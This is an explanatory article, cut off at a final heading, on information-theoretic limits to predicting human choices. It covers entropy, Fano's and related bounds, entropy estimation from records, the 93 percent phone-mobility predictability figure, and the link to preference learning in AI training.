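# Information-theoretic limits on predicting human choices, and what they mean for preference learning and manipulation

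## What it means to put a limit on predicting a choice

A predictability limit is an upper bound on how often any method can correctly predict what a person will do next. Since 2010, researchers have calculated these limits from records of where people go, what they buy and what they watch. The best-known result is a limit of 93 percent for predicting the location of mobile phone users. Most of these calculations use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. The limits matter for AI because developers train AI systems on people's choices, and a system that predicts a person well might also be able to steer that person.

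### Entropy, by way of lunch

Take Ana, an office worker who eats at the same canteen every working day. Over a long stretch she picks the sandwich on half of all days, the soup on a quarter, and the curry and the salad on an eighth each. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. An outcome with probability p contributes log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a sandwich day is worth 1 bit, a soup day 2 bits, and a curry or salad day 3 bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives

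H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

A friend guessing Ana's lunch with yes-or-no questions ("Sandwich?", then "Soup?", then "Curry?") would need 1.75 questions on average. If Ana were equally likely to choose each of the four dishes, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If she ate a sandwich every day, the entropy would be zero.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about a choice once something else is known. Suppose half of Ana's dinners are heavy and half are light, and we want to predict her lunch the next day. After a heavy dinner, she has soup half the time and a sandwich or salad a quarter of the time each, which leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. After a light dinner, she has a sandwich three-quarters of the time and curry otherwise, which leaves 0.81 bits. The average is 1.16 bits, compared with 1.75 bits without knowing about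 dinner, so that knowledge removes roughly a third of the uncertainty. Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, but a particular fact can. If someone usually eats the same lunch, learning that they have decided to try something new today makes their choice harder to predict.

The order of someone's lunches can also make them much easier to predict. Ana's colleague Ben alternates strictly between soup and sandwich. An observer who knows only his totals has one full bit of uncertainty per day, the same as for a coin toss, but knowing what he ate yesterday removes all of it. The entropy rate is the uncertainty per step that remains about the next item in a sequence when all the earlier items are known. For Ben it is zero, and for most people choosing between two lunches it is presumably between zero and one bit per day.

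### From bits to correct guesses

The best possible accuracy is the share of predictions an ideal predictor would get right, which entropy does not directly give. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, gives the standard definition. It takes the probability of the most likely next item after each possible history, then averages those probabilities over all histories, weighting each history by how often it occurs. No algorithm can do better, because no other guess is more likely to be right than the most probable item.

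A predictor who knows only Ana's overall habits does best by guessing "sandwich" every day, which is right 50 percent of the time. Guessing each lunch as often as she chooses it, with "sandwich" on a random half of days, "soup" on a random quarter and so on, would be right only 34 percent of the time. Statisticians call the ideal predictor's share of mistakes the Bayes error rate, so the limit is also called Bayes accuracy.

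The best possible accuracy usually falls as entropy rises, but two people with different entropies can have the same best possible accuracy. Someone who tosses a coin between soup and sandwich has an entropy of 1 bit and Ana has 1.75 bits, yet the best possible accuracy is 50 percent for both. Converting entropy to accuracy therefore takes another step, usually Fano's inequality, a theorem that uses entropy and the number of options to set an upper limit on accuracy.

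### Why Ana has more than one limit

A predictor's information set is everything it may know before it predicts. A stranger who has seen only the tally of Ana's past lunches can predict her lunch correctly 50 percent of the time. A flatmate who knows what she had for dinner last night can guess soup after heavy dinners and sandwich after light ones, and be right 62.5 percent of the time. Someone who has seen on today's menu that the sandwiches have run out will guess soup, while the stranger will still guess sandwich and be wrong. A cashier who sees her tray will almost always be right. Because accuracy depends on what the predictor knows, even when the person is the same, a claim like "people are 93 percent predictable" is incomplete unless it specifies the predictor's information.

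Real data show the same dependence, though less strongly. *BER-PEF* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict where users of the Foursquare app would check in next. The models were right 36.0 percent of the time in New York and 35.4 percent in Tokyo when given only past places. Adding the time of the visits, the category of the places, or both raised accuracy to between 39.4 and 39.9 percent in New York and between 38.2 and 40.5 percent in Tokyo. These figures are the scores of particular models, not limits, but the modest gains show that the added facts held information the models had not extracted from the list of places.

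Accuracy also depends on the list of options. Sandwich and salad make up five eighths of Ana's lunches, so a predictor who only has to say whether her lunch will be hot or cold can answer "cold" every day and be right 62.5 percent of the time. This predictor matches the flatmate's score without knowing anything about dinner, because the task is easier.

The limit also depends on the scoring rule. If the stranger gets two guesses a day, the limit rises from 50 to 75 percent. If the stranger instead assigns a probability to each dish, and the penalty is log₂(1/p) bits when the dish Ana picks was given probability p, the lowest achievable average penalty is 1.75 bits, which is the entropy. Developers use this logarithmic rule to train language models.

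### Shannon's guessing game

Experiments on the limits of prediction go back to 1951, when Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* described a guessing game. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, with the space counting as a twenty-seventh letter. After a wrong guess, the subject learned the right letter and moved on. In one passage, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly (69 percent). The misses fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text has more ways to continue. In another version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right. The subject got 79 of 102 letters (77 percent) on the first guess and 8 more on the second, for a total of 85 percent within two guesses.

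Shannon then varied how much text the subject could see. With no preceding letters, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18 percent of the time. Knowing one letter raises this to 29 percent. Shannon calculated both figures from frequency tables. A subject who could consult such tables got 51 of 100 first guesses right with four known letters and 80 with a hundred. Shannon proved that one more known letter can never lower an ideal predictor's chance of being right within any given number of guesses. This isn't guaranteed for human guessers, and scores in the experiment sometimes fell as the number of known letters increased.

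Shannon used the counts of first, second and later guesses to bound the entropy of English. With a hundred letters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with almost 4.8 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely. The lower bound strictly holds only for an ideal guesser. Shannon's rough calculations suggested, but did not prove, that it still held for the subjects, who guessed imperfectly.

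Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) played the same game with four language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. They gave the models stretches of real text and recorded the logarithmic penalty on each actual continuation. With a hundred characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's bounds. Shannon had read the 1951 data as levelling off at about that point, but for web text the models' average penalty kept falling out to around 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Poetry was harder to predict, and its average penalty did seem to level off. The average penalty is only an upper bound on the true entropy, since a better model might achieve a lower one.

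### The limit, the estimate and the best score

English text thus has a true entropy that nobody has observed, several published estimates of that entropy, and a lowest prediction loss achieved so far. The same is true of people's choices, and much confusion comes from treating these numbers as interchangeable.

The true limit is the best possible accuracy for a given information set, list of options and scoring rule. It can be calculated for Ana because her probabilities are invented, but nobody knows the probabilities for a real person. A ceiling estimate is a number that researchers calculate from data in the hope that it equals or exceeds the true limit. The best score so far is the highest that any actual predictor has achieved. Sampling luck aside, this score cannot exceed the true limit for the same task, so if a predictor beats a ceiling estimate, either the estimate was too low or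 the two numbers referred to different tasks.

Estimates of the limit can be far off, and it may be impossible to tell exactly how far. *BER-PEF* compared several estimates with the best accuracy among three predictors, using check-in data scrambled to varying degrees. An estimate based on entropy was consistently higher than that accuracy, by 44 percentage points on average, while one based on the Bayes error rate came within about 1 point. The closer estimate is probably better, but it started from the same learned summary of the data as one of the predictors, so both could miss the same patterns, and there is no known true value to check them against.

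Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, points out that a model of choice can fail because it makes poor use of its inputs or because the inputs hold too little information. If people value the same lottery differently depending on how an experimenter presents it, no model that sees only the prizes and odds can predict their answers perfectly. A better formula cannot fix this, so the modeller has to measure something new.

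Liang describes a yardstick called completeness, the share of the achievable improvement that a model captures:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

Guessing one of Ana's four dishes at random gives an error of 75 percent, and always guessing "sandwich" gives 50 percent. The lowest error possible with the flatmate's information is 37.5 percent, so the sandwich rule is two thirds complete, meaning it achieves two thirds of the possible improvement over random guessing. With only the stranger's information, the rule is fully complete, because no other rule could do better. In a laboratory, where many people face the same few questions, researchers can get close to the lowest achievable error by tabulating the answers to each question. Outside the laboratory, the same situation seldom recurs often enough for this to work.

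### Choices as training data

Preference learning means inferring what people want from the choices or judgments they make. Its best-known use in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard recipe (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This method is now one of several stages in training a language model.

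The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two options with equal scores are each chosen half the time. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other is chosen 73 percent of the time, and a 3-point gap raises that to 95 percent. If Ana, offered only a sandwich and soup, takes the sandwich two times in three, their scores differ by about 0.69. Choices in this model are partly random, so when two answers are nearly equally good, even a perfect reward model will often fail to predict which one the judge picked.

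Training applies the logarithmic penalty from the lunch example to the probability that the reward model gave to the chosen answer. The lowest average penalty any reward model can reach is therefore the conditional entropy of the judges' choices, given the prompt and the two answers. The usual reward model is given no information about who is judging, so its limit is for predicting the choice of an unknown judge. An assistant that has talked with one person for a year has different information, so the limit on how well it can predict that person's choices is also different.

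Suppose a reward model correctly predicts whether Ana will choose a sandwich or soup two times in three, and cannot do better. Does that also limit what it can learn about her preferences, or can it learn exactly how much she prefers sandwiches while still mispredicting a third of her choices?

Now suppose the canteen manager wants to sell more salad and moves it next to the till. Ana's chance of taking it rises from one in eight to one in four, and the extra salads replace sandwiches. The stranger's best possible accuracy drops from 50 to 37.5 percent, so her lunches are harder to predict, yet the manager sells her more salad. The other question is whether a limit on predicting people protects them at all from someone who sets out to manipulate them.

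## Theory: how entropy becomes a limit on accuracy

To calculate most published limits on predicting people, researchers estimate the entropy rate of a person's record, then convert it into the highest accuracy that this entropy rate allows. A theorem justifies the conversion, but the estimate is less reliable. If the estimate is too high, the calculated limit on accuracy is too low, and a good enough predictor could exceed it.

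### Fano's inequality

Robert Fano derived the theorem while teaching at MIT in the early 1950s. Suppose a predictor guesses which of N options a person will pick next and is right with probability P. Let S be the entropy of the choice given everything the predictor knows (papers on predictability usually write S where information theorists write H). Anyone who sees the guess can work out the actual choice by asking two questions.

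One is whether the guess was right. The answer is yes or no, and its entropy is

h(P) = P log₂(1/P) + (1 − P) log₂(1/(1 − P)).

This is the binary entropy. It equals 1 bit when P is one half and zero when P is 0 or 1.

The other question, which only comes up after a miss, is which of the remaining N − 1 options the person picked. Its entropy is at most log₂(N − 1) bits, the value for equally likely options, and misses make up a share 1 − P of all guesses. The two answers together always identify the choice, so the choice cannot be more uncertain than the answers are:

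S ≤ h(P) + (1 − P) log₂(N − 1).

Some histories make the next choice easier to predict than others, so P and S are averages over many histories. The 2025 review by Xu and colleagues shows why the inequality still holds after averaging. The right-hand side is concave in P, meaning its graph bends downward, so its average over different histories never exceeds its value at the average P (Jensen's inequality).

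Ana's lunches fit the rule. The stranger who always guesses "sandwich" is right half the time, so the right-hand side is 1 + ½ × 1.58 = 1.79 bits, slightly more than the entropy of her choices, 1.75 bits.

To get a ceiling, researchers run the inequality backwards. As P climbs from 1/N to 1, the right-hand side falls from log₂ N to zero, and any accuracy that brings it below S is impossible. The highest accuracy still allowed is the solution of

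S = h(P) + (1 − P) log₂(N − 1),

which a computer finds by trial and error. For Ana it is 52.6 percent, against a true limit of 50. The excess arises because the formula allows for the case where soup, curry and salad are equally likely, while Ana has soup twice as often as either of the others.

Typical values in the 2010 phone-location study behind the 93 percent figure were an entropy of 0.8 bits and 64 options. At P = 0.93, the binary entropy is 0.37 bits and the second term is 0.07 × 5.98 = 0.42 bits, for a total of 0.79 bits. This is slightly below 0.8, so the ceiling is just under 93 percent. With the same entropy but only two options, the second term is zero and the ceiling is 76 percent.

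For a fixed entropy, having more options makes someone look more predictable, because each miss can account for more of the uncertainty. With 64 options, a miss leaves up to 6 bits of uncertainty about where the person went, so a few misses are enough to account for 0.8 bits. With two options, a miss reveals the answer, so all the uncertainty has to come from not knowing whether the guess is right, and it takes many more misses to reach 0.8 bits.

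The ceiling keeps rising as the list grows, to 95 percent for a thousand options and 97 percent for a million. Xu, Ding and Li (2026), in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, object to the formula for this reason. An online shop can count the whole catalogue, the items that pass a first filter, or the items sampled for a test, and each count gives a different ceiling for the same customer.

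### How low the true limit can be

Fano's inequality gives only an upper bound on accuracy. In 1970, Martin Hellman and Josef Raviv published a lower bound of 1 − S/2 on the best possible accuracy.

To prove the bound, let p be the probability of the most likely option after some history. If p is at least ½, merging all the other options into one cannot raise the entropy, so S is at least the binary entropy h(p). Between p = ½ and p = 1, h(p) lies on or above the line 2(1 − p), because the two meet at both ends and the curve bulges upward. If p is below ½, every option carries at least log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so S is at least log₂(1/p), which lies above the same line. In both cases S ≥ 2(1 − p), which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − S/2. This bound is linear in S, so it also holds when p and S are averaged over histories.

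For 0.8 bits this gives a best possible accuracy of at least 60 percent. With 64 options, the best possible accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 60 to 93 percent, and both extremes can occur. If Carla spends 93 percent of her hours at her usual place for that hour, and the rest spread evenly over 63 other places, an ideal predictor is right 93 percent of the time. A second person, Dan, is certain to be at home in one hour out of five, and in the other four he is equally likely to be in either of two places. His entropy is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 bits, the same as Carla's to within rounding, but no predictor can be right about him more than 0.2 + 0.8 × ½ = 60 percent of the time. A study that reported only the entropy and the Fano ceiling would make them look equally predictable.

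Xu, Ding and Li prove a different lower bound, 2^−S. The most likely option, with probability p, has the least surprise, log₂(1/p). The average surprise S is therefore at least log₂(1/p), so p is at least 2^−S. They interpret 2^S as an effective number of options, so a choice with 0.8 bits of entropy is as uncertain as one among 1.74 equally likely options. At 0.8 bits, their bound is 57 percent, slightly weaker than Hellman and Raviv's bound, 1 − S/2. Above one bit, 2^−S is the stronger bound. For Ana's 1.75 bits, it gives 30 percent, while 1 − S/2 gives only 12.5 percent.

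The advantage of 2^−S is that it does not require counting the options. Its inventors propose it as a measure of how hard a recommendation task is, and their tests on real data are discussed with the online records. But it is a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy, so it cannot replace the upper bound that people want from Fano's inequality. A developer can use it to show that 57 percent accuracy is attainable, but not to determine whether 80 percent is.

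### Estimating entropy from repetition

So far we have assumed that the entropy is known. For a real person, researchers have to estimate it from one record, usually with a method derived from the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithms.

The idea is that predictable sequences repeat themselves in long stretches. If the entropy rate is S, a typical stretch of L items has a probability of about 2^−SL. A record of n items offers about n places where an earlier copy could start, so a copy is likely to exist as long as 2^SL is smaller than n. The longest stretch that has occurred before should therefore be about log₂(n)/S items long. Turning this round gives the estimator:

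S ≈ log₂(n) / (average of Λ),

where Λ, worked out for each position in the record, is the length of the shortest stretch starting there that has not occurred earlier. That is one more than the longest stretch that has.

Ana's colleague Ben strictly alternates between soup (A) and sandwich (B), so his true entropy rate is zero, which makes him a good test. Eight days of his lunches give the following values.

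| Day | Lunch | Longest stretch from here found in earlier days | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 1 |
| 2 | B | none | 1 |
| 3 | A | AB | 3 |
| 4 | B | BA | 3 |
| 5 | A | ABAB | 5 |
| 6 | B | BAB | 4 |
| 7 | A | AB | 3 |
| 8 | B | B | 2 |

The values of Λ add up to 22, an average of 2.75. Since log₂(8) is 3, the estimate is 3/2.75 = 1.09 bits per day. The man is perfectly predictable, but this estimate is above 1 bit, which is the entropy of a fair coin toss and the maximum for two options, so Fano's equation has no solution. A longer record reduces the error. After 1,024 days, the average Λ is about 257 and the estimate falls to 0.04 bits.

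The ceiling depends heavily on details of the calculation. From day 5 on, the whole remainder of Ben's record has occurred before, and early descriptions of the method left unclear what Λ should be in that case. They also omitted the base of the logarithm. In *On Predictability of Time Series*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2018) found that many researchers had used the natural logarithm in the entropy estimate and base 2 in Fano's equation, which shrinks every entropy by 31 percent and raises every ceiling. They recalculated ceilings for 22 people at a university in Bucharest whose phones had logged which other participants came near. The average ceiling for predicting the next encounter fell from 63 percent with the mismatched logarithms to 39 percent with matching ones. The 2025 review still has the natural-logarithm version next to a base-2 Fano equation.

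The same paper reports that the estimator does badly on highly random sequences even with the right logarithm. Fano's curve makes this worse because it is nearly flat at the random end, so a small error in entropy becomes a large error in the accuracy ceiling. If someone picks evenly among ten options, the true entropy is 3.32 bits and the best possible accuracy is 10 percent. An estimate of 3.2 bits, less than 4 percent too low, gives a ceiling of 24 percent.

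Even when calculated correctly, the estimator is guaranteed to approach the true value only if the source is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time, and ergodic, meaning that one long record is representative of everything the source does. A person who changes jobs halfway through the record violates stationarity, as does someone whose taste in food gradually changes.

The record must also be very long. *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series* (Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock, 2008) shows that the systematic error of such estimators shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the length of the record. Halving the error therefore means squaring the length, say from a thousand items to a million. In simulations with a million binary symbols, an estimator closely related to the formula above underestimated the entropy of a biased coin by 14 percent,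 and a variant overestimated it by 10 percent. For a source that switched slowly between three hidden states, the first estimate was 43 percent too low and the second 11 percent too high. A researcher with a single record of unknown origin can't tell whether an estimate is too low or too high.

### Compression bounds entropy from the wrong side

Gao and colleagues got much better results from context-tree weighting, a method that predicts each symbol by blending many models with different memory lengths. Its error was 0.04 percent for the biased coin and 2.5 percent for the source with hidden states. The method's estimate is the length of a working compressed file, and Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless compression scheme can use fewer bits per item, on average, than the entropy rate. Apart from chance variation, the method therefore never underestimates the entropy rate, a guarantee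 that the match-length formulas lack.

That guarantee cannot set a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a program compresses a thousand of someone's soup-or-sandwich choices into 800 bits. The entropy rate is then at most 0.8 bits per choice, and by Hellman and Raviv's bound the best possible accuracy is at least 60 percent. Putting 0.8 into Fano's equation gives 76 percent, but that is a valid ceiling only if the entropy rate is at least 0.8 bits, which the compressed file does not establish. If a better program compressed the same choices into 400 bits, the lower bound would rise to 80 percent, above the supposed ceiling of 76 percent, and Fano's equation would give a new ceiling of 92 percent, although the person's habits had not changed.

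Compression gives an upper bound on entropy, so it can show only a minimum level of predictability. A ceiling on accuracy requires a lower bound on entropy, which compression does not provide. Han, Sun and Zheng (2018) make this objection to the phone-location estimate in *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility*. They add that short records and long lists of places make the overestimate of entropy worse, and they cite a neural network that predicted car trips more accurately than such a limit allowed.

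The two stages of the calculation can also err in opposite directions. Fano's formula tends to set the accuracy limit too high, while overestimating the entropy lowers it. These errors may cancel, but a researcher who doesn't know the size of either cannot tell whether the published limit is too high or too low.

Without assumptions about the source, no statistical method can prove more than a tiny lower bound on its entropy. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes N independent samples and returns a number that is, with high confidence, no greater than the true entropy, whatever the distribution. They prove that this number can almost never exceed about 2 log₂ N bits plus a small constant.

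The proof replaces the original distribution with a substitute that keeps the most common outcomes as they are and moves all the rare ones onto a long but finite list. If the list is much longer than N², a sample of N will almost never contain the same rare outcome twice, so the sample looks just as it would have under the original distribution. Yet the substitute's entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of its number of outcomes. A procedure that avoids overestimating that entropy has to return a small number, and it has to do the same for the original, because the sample doesn't show which distribution it came from.

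Suppose researchers have a year of hourly location records for each of a million people, and each person's year is an independent draw from the same distribution. Under this result, the highest lower bound on entropy they could certify is about 48 bits for the whole year, or 0.005 bits per hour, whereas the phone study's typical estimate was 0.8 bits per hour. Upper bounds, such as a model's average logarithmic penalty on fresh data, are easier to establish because their statistical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

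McAllester and Stratos remark that lower bounds on entropy would amount to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence", since they would rule out any future model that finds structure present models miss. The possibility of even a modestly better model poses the same obstacle to proving such a bound. Language models kept finding structure in English further and further back in the text without being superintelligent.

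Some assumptions make it possible to establish a ceiling on accuracy. If Ana's lunch depends only on last night's dinner, and that dependence never changes, then a few hundred lunches after each kind of dinner are enough to estimate her probabilities closely, and the limit of 62.5 percent follows. But that limit is only as reliable as the assumption that nothing else affects her choice, which her lunch records can't confirm. Someone might later discover that she avoids soup on days with an afternoon meeting.

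### A sequence that only looks random

The extreme case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks like coin tosses. Suppose Ben stops alternating between soup and a sandwich and lets an app choose. The app starts with a random 128-bit seed and uses a fixed rule to compute every later lunch from it.

The seed determines everything, so all Ben's future lunches together have at most 128 bits of entropy, and the entropy rate over an endless record is zero. A predictor with unlimited computing power could test every possible seed against the first few hundred lunches, keep the one that fits, and predict every later lunch correctly. By the definition used throughout this field, Ben's best possible accuracy is therefore 100 percent. But a Lempel-Ziv estimate of the entropy rate would settle near 1 bit per day, and Fano's equation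 would then give an accuracy ceiling near 50 percent.

No ordinary test would expose the mistake, because a generator only counts as pseudorandom if no feasible test can tell its output from true coin tosses. Trying to compress the output is one such test, so, as *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) points out, the common compression program gzip would rarely shrink it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines entropy relative to an observer with limited computing time. Under that definition, the output of a cryptographic generator has nearly the maximum entropy for any observer whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

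People presumably do not make choices by running ciphers in their heads, and they are generally thought to be poor at behaving randomly when asked to. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) calls it conceivable that networks of simple, deterministic model neurons could look unpredictable to neurologists, but leaves the proof as a challenge. Still, the cipher example shows that a record of choices alone cannot distinguish real randomness from order that the method misses. The same problem could arise in milder cases, such as a habit that depends on something nobody recorded.

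The example can also be read in favour of the estimates. No actual AI system has unlimited computing power, so one that knew only Ben's past lunches would stay stuck near 50 percent. The estimate would be right for every real system with only that data, even though it would be wrong for an ideal predictor. That makes it useful to anyone who only wants to know how well practical systems can do, but it depends on what those systems know. Anybody who copies the seed from Ben's phone can go from 50 to 100 percent with hardly any computing.

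### An exact result for logarithmic loss

Much of the slack between entropy and accuracy disappears if the predictor states probabilities and pays the logarithmic penalty (also called log loss). Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, sets out the result, crediting it to earlier work on climate prediction. The average penalty of any forecast splits exactly into two parts:

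average penalty = conditional entropy + divergence.

The conditional entropy depends only on the person and the information set. The divergence is the extra loss from stating the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and is zero only when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

After one of Ana's heavy dinners, a flatmate who states the true probabilities (one half for soup, a quarter each for sandwich and salad) receives an average penalty of 1.5 bits. An overconfident flatmate who puts 80 percent on soup and 10 percent on each of the others averages 1.82 bits, or 0.32 more. Both would guess soup, so their accuracy is the same and the overconfidence affects only the penalty.

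Averaged over heavy and light dinners, perfect use of this knowledge lowers the penalty from 1.75 bits to 1.16. The difference of 0.59 bits is the mutual information between dinner and lunch, and it is the largest improvement that knowing about dinner can bring. This limit is exact, so calculating it requires no inequality or count of the options. Catt (2026) concludes in a companion paper, *On the Limits of Prediction*, that a better forecasting method reduces the divergence, but only more information reduces the rest of the penalty.

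The exactness does not carry over to accuracy, because information can lower the logarithmic penalty without raising the share of correct guesses. Suppose a customer chooses the sandwich over the soup 90 percent of the time on busy days and 60 percent on quiet ones, with equal numbers of each. Knowing which kind of day it is lowers the average penalty by 0.09 bits. But the best guess is "sandwich" on both kinds of day, so accuracy stays at 75 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the information was worthless, although it shows how strongly the customer leans towards the sandwich on each kind of day.

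Pinsker's inequality implies that I bits of information about a choice can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(0.35 × I). If a fact about someone carries only 0.01 bits about their next choice, knowing it can raise the share of correct guesses by at most about 6 percentage points, whatever the prediction method.

Mutual information is also hard to measure, because it is a difference between two entropies and data reliably provide only an upper bound on each. McAllester and Stratos point out that subtracting one upper bound from another can give a number that is too high or too low. They used this method with neural language models to estimate the mutual information between pairs of related news articles, and got a plausible 120 bits. When they shuffled the pairs so that the articles were unrelated, the estimate was −2.4 bits, although true mutual information is never negative.

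## Phone location records and the 93 percent estimate

The 93 percent figure comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010), which used three months of a phone company's billing records to estimate how often an ideal predictor could identify where each customer would be in the next hour. Two years earlier, their research group, led by the physicist Albert-László Barabási at Northeastern University, had found from the records of 100,000 phone users that people tend to return to places they have visited before.

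### Billing records and their gaps

The company logged the nearest phone tower each time a customer used the phone. A tower covered about 3 square kilometres on average, so a "location" is closer to a neighbourhood than to an address. The researchers listed the tower for each hour of the three months, which gave every customer a sequence of roughly 2,200 entries. One customer moved among 22 towers within 30 kilometres, and another moved among 76 towers across about 90 kilometres.

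The researchers selected 50,000 people from about 10 million customers. Northeastern University described the selection as random in its press release, *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (Northeastern Global News), but the researchers set two conditions. Each person had to have visited more than two towers and used the phone at least once every two hours on average, counting nights. This left out people who seldom used a phone and people who hardly left home, who are presumably the easiest to predict.

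Even among these frequent callers, a typical user's location was unknown in about 70 percent of hours, because people make calls in bursts with long silences in between. These gaps distort the entropy estimate. The Lempel-Ziv estimator depends on repeated stretches, such as the long runs of the same tower produced by someone who spends the day at the office and the evening at home. With so many hours missing, the next known location is often several hours later and somewhere else, so much of the repetition is lost.

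To correct for this, Song and colleagues measured how the estimated entropy changed with the share of missing hours, then extrapolated to zero missing hours. They tested the method on 100 users whose location was known for every hour, and it performed well as long as fewer than 80 percent of hours were missing. They then dropped the 5,000 people with the most gaps, which left 45,000, all below that threshold.

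*An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) provides some independent support for this kind of correction. It used denser location data from 849 people, and its own extrapolation came within 10 percent of the true entropy when half of a sequence was missing. An error of that size would matter little here, since raising a typical user's entropy from 0.8 to 0.88 bits would lower the ceiling with 64 places only from 93 to 92 percent.

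The larger worry is that the missing hours may differ from the known ones. People might phone more when they are trying to meet someone, and less when they are in a cinema or asleep. The known hours would then be a biased sample of the person's life. Also, 100 people with complete records may not be typical of those who go half a day without using their phones. *Complete trajectory reconstruction from sparse mobile phone data* (2019) describes a method for filling such gaps and reports that the gaps may have biased several well-known results about movement, including its predictability.

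### Three entropies and their ceilings

Song and colleagues calculated three entropies for every user. The random entropy treats all the places the person visited as equally likely, so it is log₂ N for N places. The frequency-only entropy uses how often the person was at each place but ignores the order of the visits. For Ana's four lunch dishes, the random entropy would be 2 bits and the frequency-only entropy 1.75 bits. The third, which they call the actual entropy, also accounts for the order of the visits and the time spent at each place. It corresponds to the entropy rate.

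The random entropy peaked at about 6 bits, which corresponds to 64 equally likely places. Fano's inequality then gives a ceiling close to zero, because a random guess among 64 places is right less than 2 percent of the time. Ceilings from the frequency-only entropy varied widely from person to person, with a peak around 30 percent. The actual entropy peaked at 0.8 bits, and the ceilings calculated from it clustered tightly around 93 percent, with none below 80 percent.

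Most of the apparent predictability therefore comes from order and timing. Part of it comes from people staying where they are, since someone at the office at two o'clock is usually still there at three. Later researchers tried to separate this effect from the ability to predict where people go next.

The paper also expresses 0.8 bits as an uncertainty of fewer than two locations. This is the uncertainty that remains once the predictor knows the person's history, and the likely locations change through the day. At seven in the evening, they might be the gym and the supermarket. People can therefore be this predictable without nearly always being at home or at work. A typical user's two most visited places accounted for only about 60 percent of the time, and it took several dozen places to cover nearly all of it.

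### What a weekly timetable achieves

A much simpler calculation gives a rough idea of how close a predictor could come to 93 percent. For each of the 168 hours in a week, such as Mondays from 8 to 9 a.m., the researchers found each user's usual place, meaning the tower their phone had connected to most often. Users were at their usual place for the hour about 70 percent of the time. The share rose to about 90 percent at night and was lowest between noon and 1 p.m. and between 6 and 7 p.m., when many people are on the move.

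Song and colleagues call this share a lower bound on predictability, because a weekly timetable ignores where the person was an hour ago. But it probably overstates somewhat how well the timetable would predict a new week, because the most visited place and the share of time spent there are both calculated from the same weeks. Three months contain about thirteen Mondays, and with 70 percent of hours missing, only about four of them would have a known location at 8 a.m. If someone is equally likely to be at either of two towers at that hour, the more common tower in those four Mondays will account for 69 percent of the visits on average, although nobody could predict the next Monday's tower correctly more than 50 percent of the time. The overstatement is negligible for someone who is in the same place nine times out of ten, so the night-time figure is fairly reliable, but the midday one may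 be too high.

If both numbers are right, the best possible accuracy is between 70 and 93 percent. That range is wide, since a predictor that reached 93 percent would make fewer than a quarter as many mistakes as the timetable. The 93 percent is only an estimated upper limit, although the paper calls it the "potential" predictability, which suggests that somebody could reach it.

### Travellers and homebodies

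"Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility" describes the 93 percent as less surprising than how little it varied from person to person. The researchers had expected people who travel far to be harder to predict. They measured how far people travel by the radius of gyration, roughly the typical distance between a person's locations and the centre of those locations. Most people had a radius of between 1 and 10 kilometres, while a few regularly covered hundreds. Yet the ceiling on predictability hardly changed above 10 kilometres, even for people with a radius of 100 kilometres or more.

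Age and gender made no difference to the ceiling. Language group, population density, and whether people lived in a town or the countryside made only insignificant differences.

Some of this uniformity comes from the way Fano's formula converts entropy into accuracy. With 64 places, entropies of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 bits give ceilings of 97, 93 and 84 percent, so a fourfold difference in entropy lowers the ceiling by only 13 points. Having more places also raises the ceiling slightly, from 91 percent with 22 towers to 93 with 76 at the same 0.8 bits. This raises the travellers' ceilings and could hide a modest real difference between them and other people. Still, no ceiling fell below 80 percent, which rules out a large group of people with very high estimated entropy, so the uniformity isn't purely an artefact of the formula.

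"Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility" also divides each person's timetable score by the score of a random guess, 1/N, and reports that this ratio is higher for people who travel more. This result, which the paper calls counterintuitive, is weaker than it looks because people who travel more tend to visit more places, which makes a random guess worse. If the timetable were right 70 percent of the time for both of the customers described earlier, the ratio would be about 15 for the one with 22 towers and 53 for the one with 76, although neither would be easier to predict.

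### From whereabouts to "human behavior"

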